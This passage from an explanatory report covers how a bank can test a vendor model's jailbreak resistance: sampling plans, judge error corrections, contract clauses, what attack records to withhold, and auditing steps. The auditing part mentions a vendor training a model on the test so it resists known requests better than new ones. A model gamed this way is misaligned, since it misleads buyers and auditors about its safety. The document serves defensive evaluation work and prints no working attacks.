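This protects the bank but can fail good vendors. A model with a true rate of 2%, well inside the limit, has only a 30% chance of passing (0.98⁵⁹). A longer test that allows a few successful attacks gives the vendor a fairer chance and protects the bank equally well.

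| True conversation rate | Passes with 0 successes in 59 | Passes with up to 4 in 181 | Passes with up to 9 in 311 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| 3% | 17% | 37% | 54% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Engineers call a curve of these chances an operating characteristic curve. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, explains it for US military testers, who face the same problem. In one of his examples, a system may fail at most 10% of the time, and the test allows up to two failures in 50 trials. A system that fails 5% of the time, half the allowed rate, passes the test 54% of the time. Truett advises naming one level that should pass and one that should fail, then choosing a test that separates them at an affordable cost. For the bank, these levels might be 2% and 5%. A test of 181 conversations would then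 be a reasonable compromise, and 311 would be better if the budget allows.

The arithmetic assumes that the conversations are independent, so the tester should draw 181 different requests at random from one larger pool and hold one conversation about each. The attacker shouldn't use what it learns in one conversation in later ones. The result then applies to that attacker, turn limit and pool of requests.

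Both sides must also agree on the stopping rule in advance. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* includes plans that let an inspector take another sample before deciding, but the calculation for those plans accounts for the second sample. Suppose the bank sees one success in 59 conversations and then decides to extend the test to 93, because a test planned at 93 would have allowed one success. A model with a true success rate of 5% now has a 7.5% chance of passing, because it can pass at either 59 or 93 conversations.

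People can read all 181 conversations, but a larger test will need an automated judge, and the pass mark must then allow for the judge's errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the observed rate, using the same formula as the earlier correction for judge errors. If the judge catches 85% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures, a limit of 5% becomes 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95, or 6.15%. The method then subtracts a margin for sampling error in both the test and the check on the judge. With 1,000 judged conversations and a human-labelled set of 50 successes and 200 failures, the margin is about 2.0 percentage points, so the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 4.1% of conversations. More than half of the variance behind that margin comes from the 200 labelled failures, so the bank would gain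 more by labelling extra failures than by running extra conversations. Feng and colleagues tested the method on datasets of hateful comments and unsafe replies, not on long jailbreak conversations, where a judge's accuracy may vary more.

A limit of 5% would be far too high for help with weapons. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that establishing a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and 0.01% takes almost 30,000. For rare and severe harms, a buyer has to rely more on expert searches and on safeguards outside the model.

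### A contract request

The bank could start from this draft and have a lawyer adapt it:

1. **Results.** Before signature, the vendor gives the buyer a completed results sheet for the configuration the buyer will use, with single-turn and multi-turn results on the same requests.
2. **Permission.** The vendor authorises the buyer and its auditor to run jailbreak tests from named accounts and will not restrict those accounts for doing so.
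3. **Acceptance.** The buyer accepts the model if no more than 4 of 181 conversations succeed. An annex, signed before testing, fixes the source of the requests, the attacker, the turn limit, the judge and the definition of success.
4. **Updates.** The vendor gives 14 days' notice before it changes the model, its filters or its default settings, and the buyer repeats the test with new requests. The vendor may install an urgent security fix at once, with a test to follow within 14 days.
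5. **Failure.** If an update fails, the buyer may keep the previous version or end the contract without penalty. The vendor may resubmit once, after it describes what it changed.
6. **Records.** The tester keeps every request, reply and verdict for two years and shows them to the auditor on request.

The clause on updates will often apply. Gray Swan lists five reports on new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, so an annual test could describe a model that the vendor has already replaced. The limit on resubmissions matters because any test can give a wrong result. A vendor whose model is exactly at the 5% limit would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten submissions.

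### What to publish and what to withhold

A results sheet contains nothing that would help an attacker write a jailbreak. The records behind it do, so the tester should divide them.

| Material | For the public | For the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Definition and success rate of each family | Working prompts and conversations |
| Harmful replies | Number and severity | Full text, on a secure system |
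| Test requests | Number for each kind of harm | Full text |
| Individual results | Success or failure under an identifier | The matching transcripts and verdicts |

Gray Swan already works this way with its private benchmarks, and FAR.AI held some attacks back from its leaderboard. The Stanford AIMS Lab shows how six models did on each of 48 items from a restricted jailbreak benchmark, but stores only an identifier for each question. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST now also tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

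Secrecy needs limits too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but want researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other developers whose models have the same weakness. The agreements they criticise are much stricter. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty programme, for example, forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent.

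If the public can't see the attacks, someone else has to check the result. Brundage (2026), writing with many co-authors on audits of leading AI companies, finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents those developers, accepts that third parties can help to confirm such claims. For a results sheet, an auditor could work in four steps:

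1. Before the test, the tester gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of the request file (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file). Afterwards, the auditor checks that the file still matches, so nobody can have dropped awkward requests.
2. The auditor compares the number of attempts in the records with the provider's usage logs, which would reveal unreported runs, and recalculates every rate and interval.
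3. The auditor reads all the recorded successes and a random sample of the recorded failures without seeing the judge's verdicts. If 59 randomly chosen failures contain no missed success, the auditor can be 95% confident that the judge mislabelled fewer than about 5% of them.
4. The auditor repeats some of the attacks on the same model version and adds new requests that the vendor has never seen. If the model resists the old requests much better than equally difficult new ones, the vendor may have trained it on the test.

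The third step matters for Larch 2. If 5% of the 340 conversations scored as failures were really successes, its multi-turn rate would be about 19% instead of 15%. Reading all 340 would remove that doubt and would probably take two people a few days.
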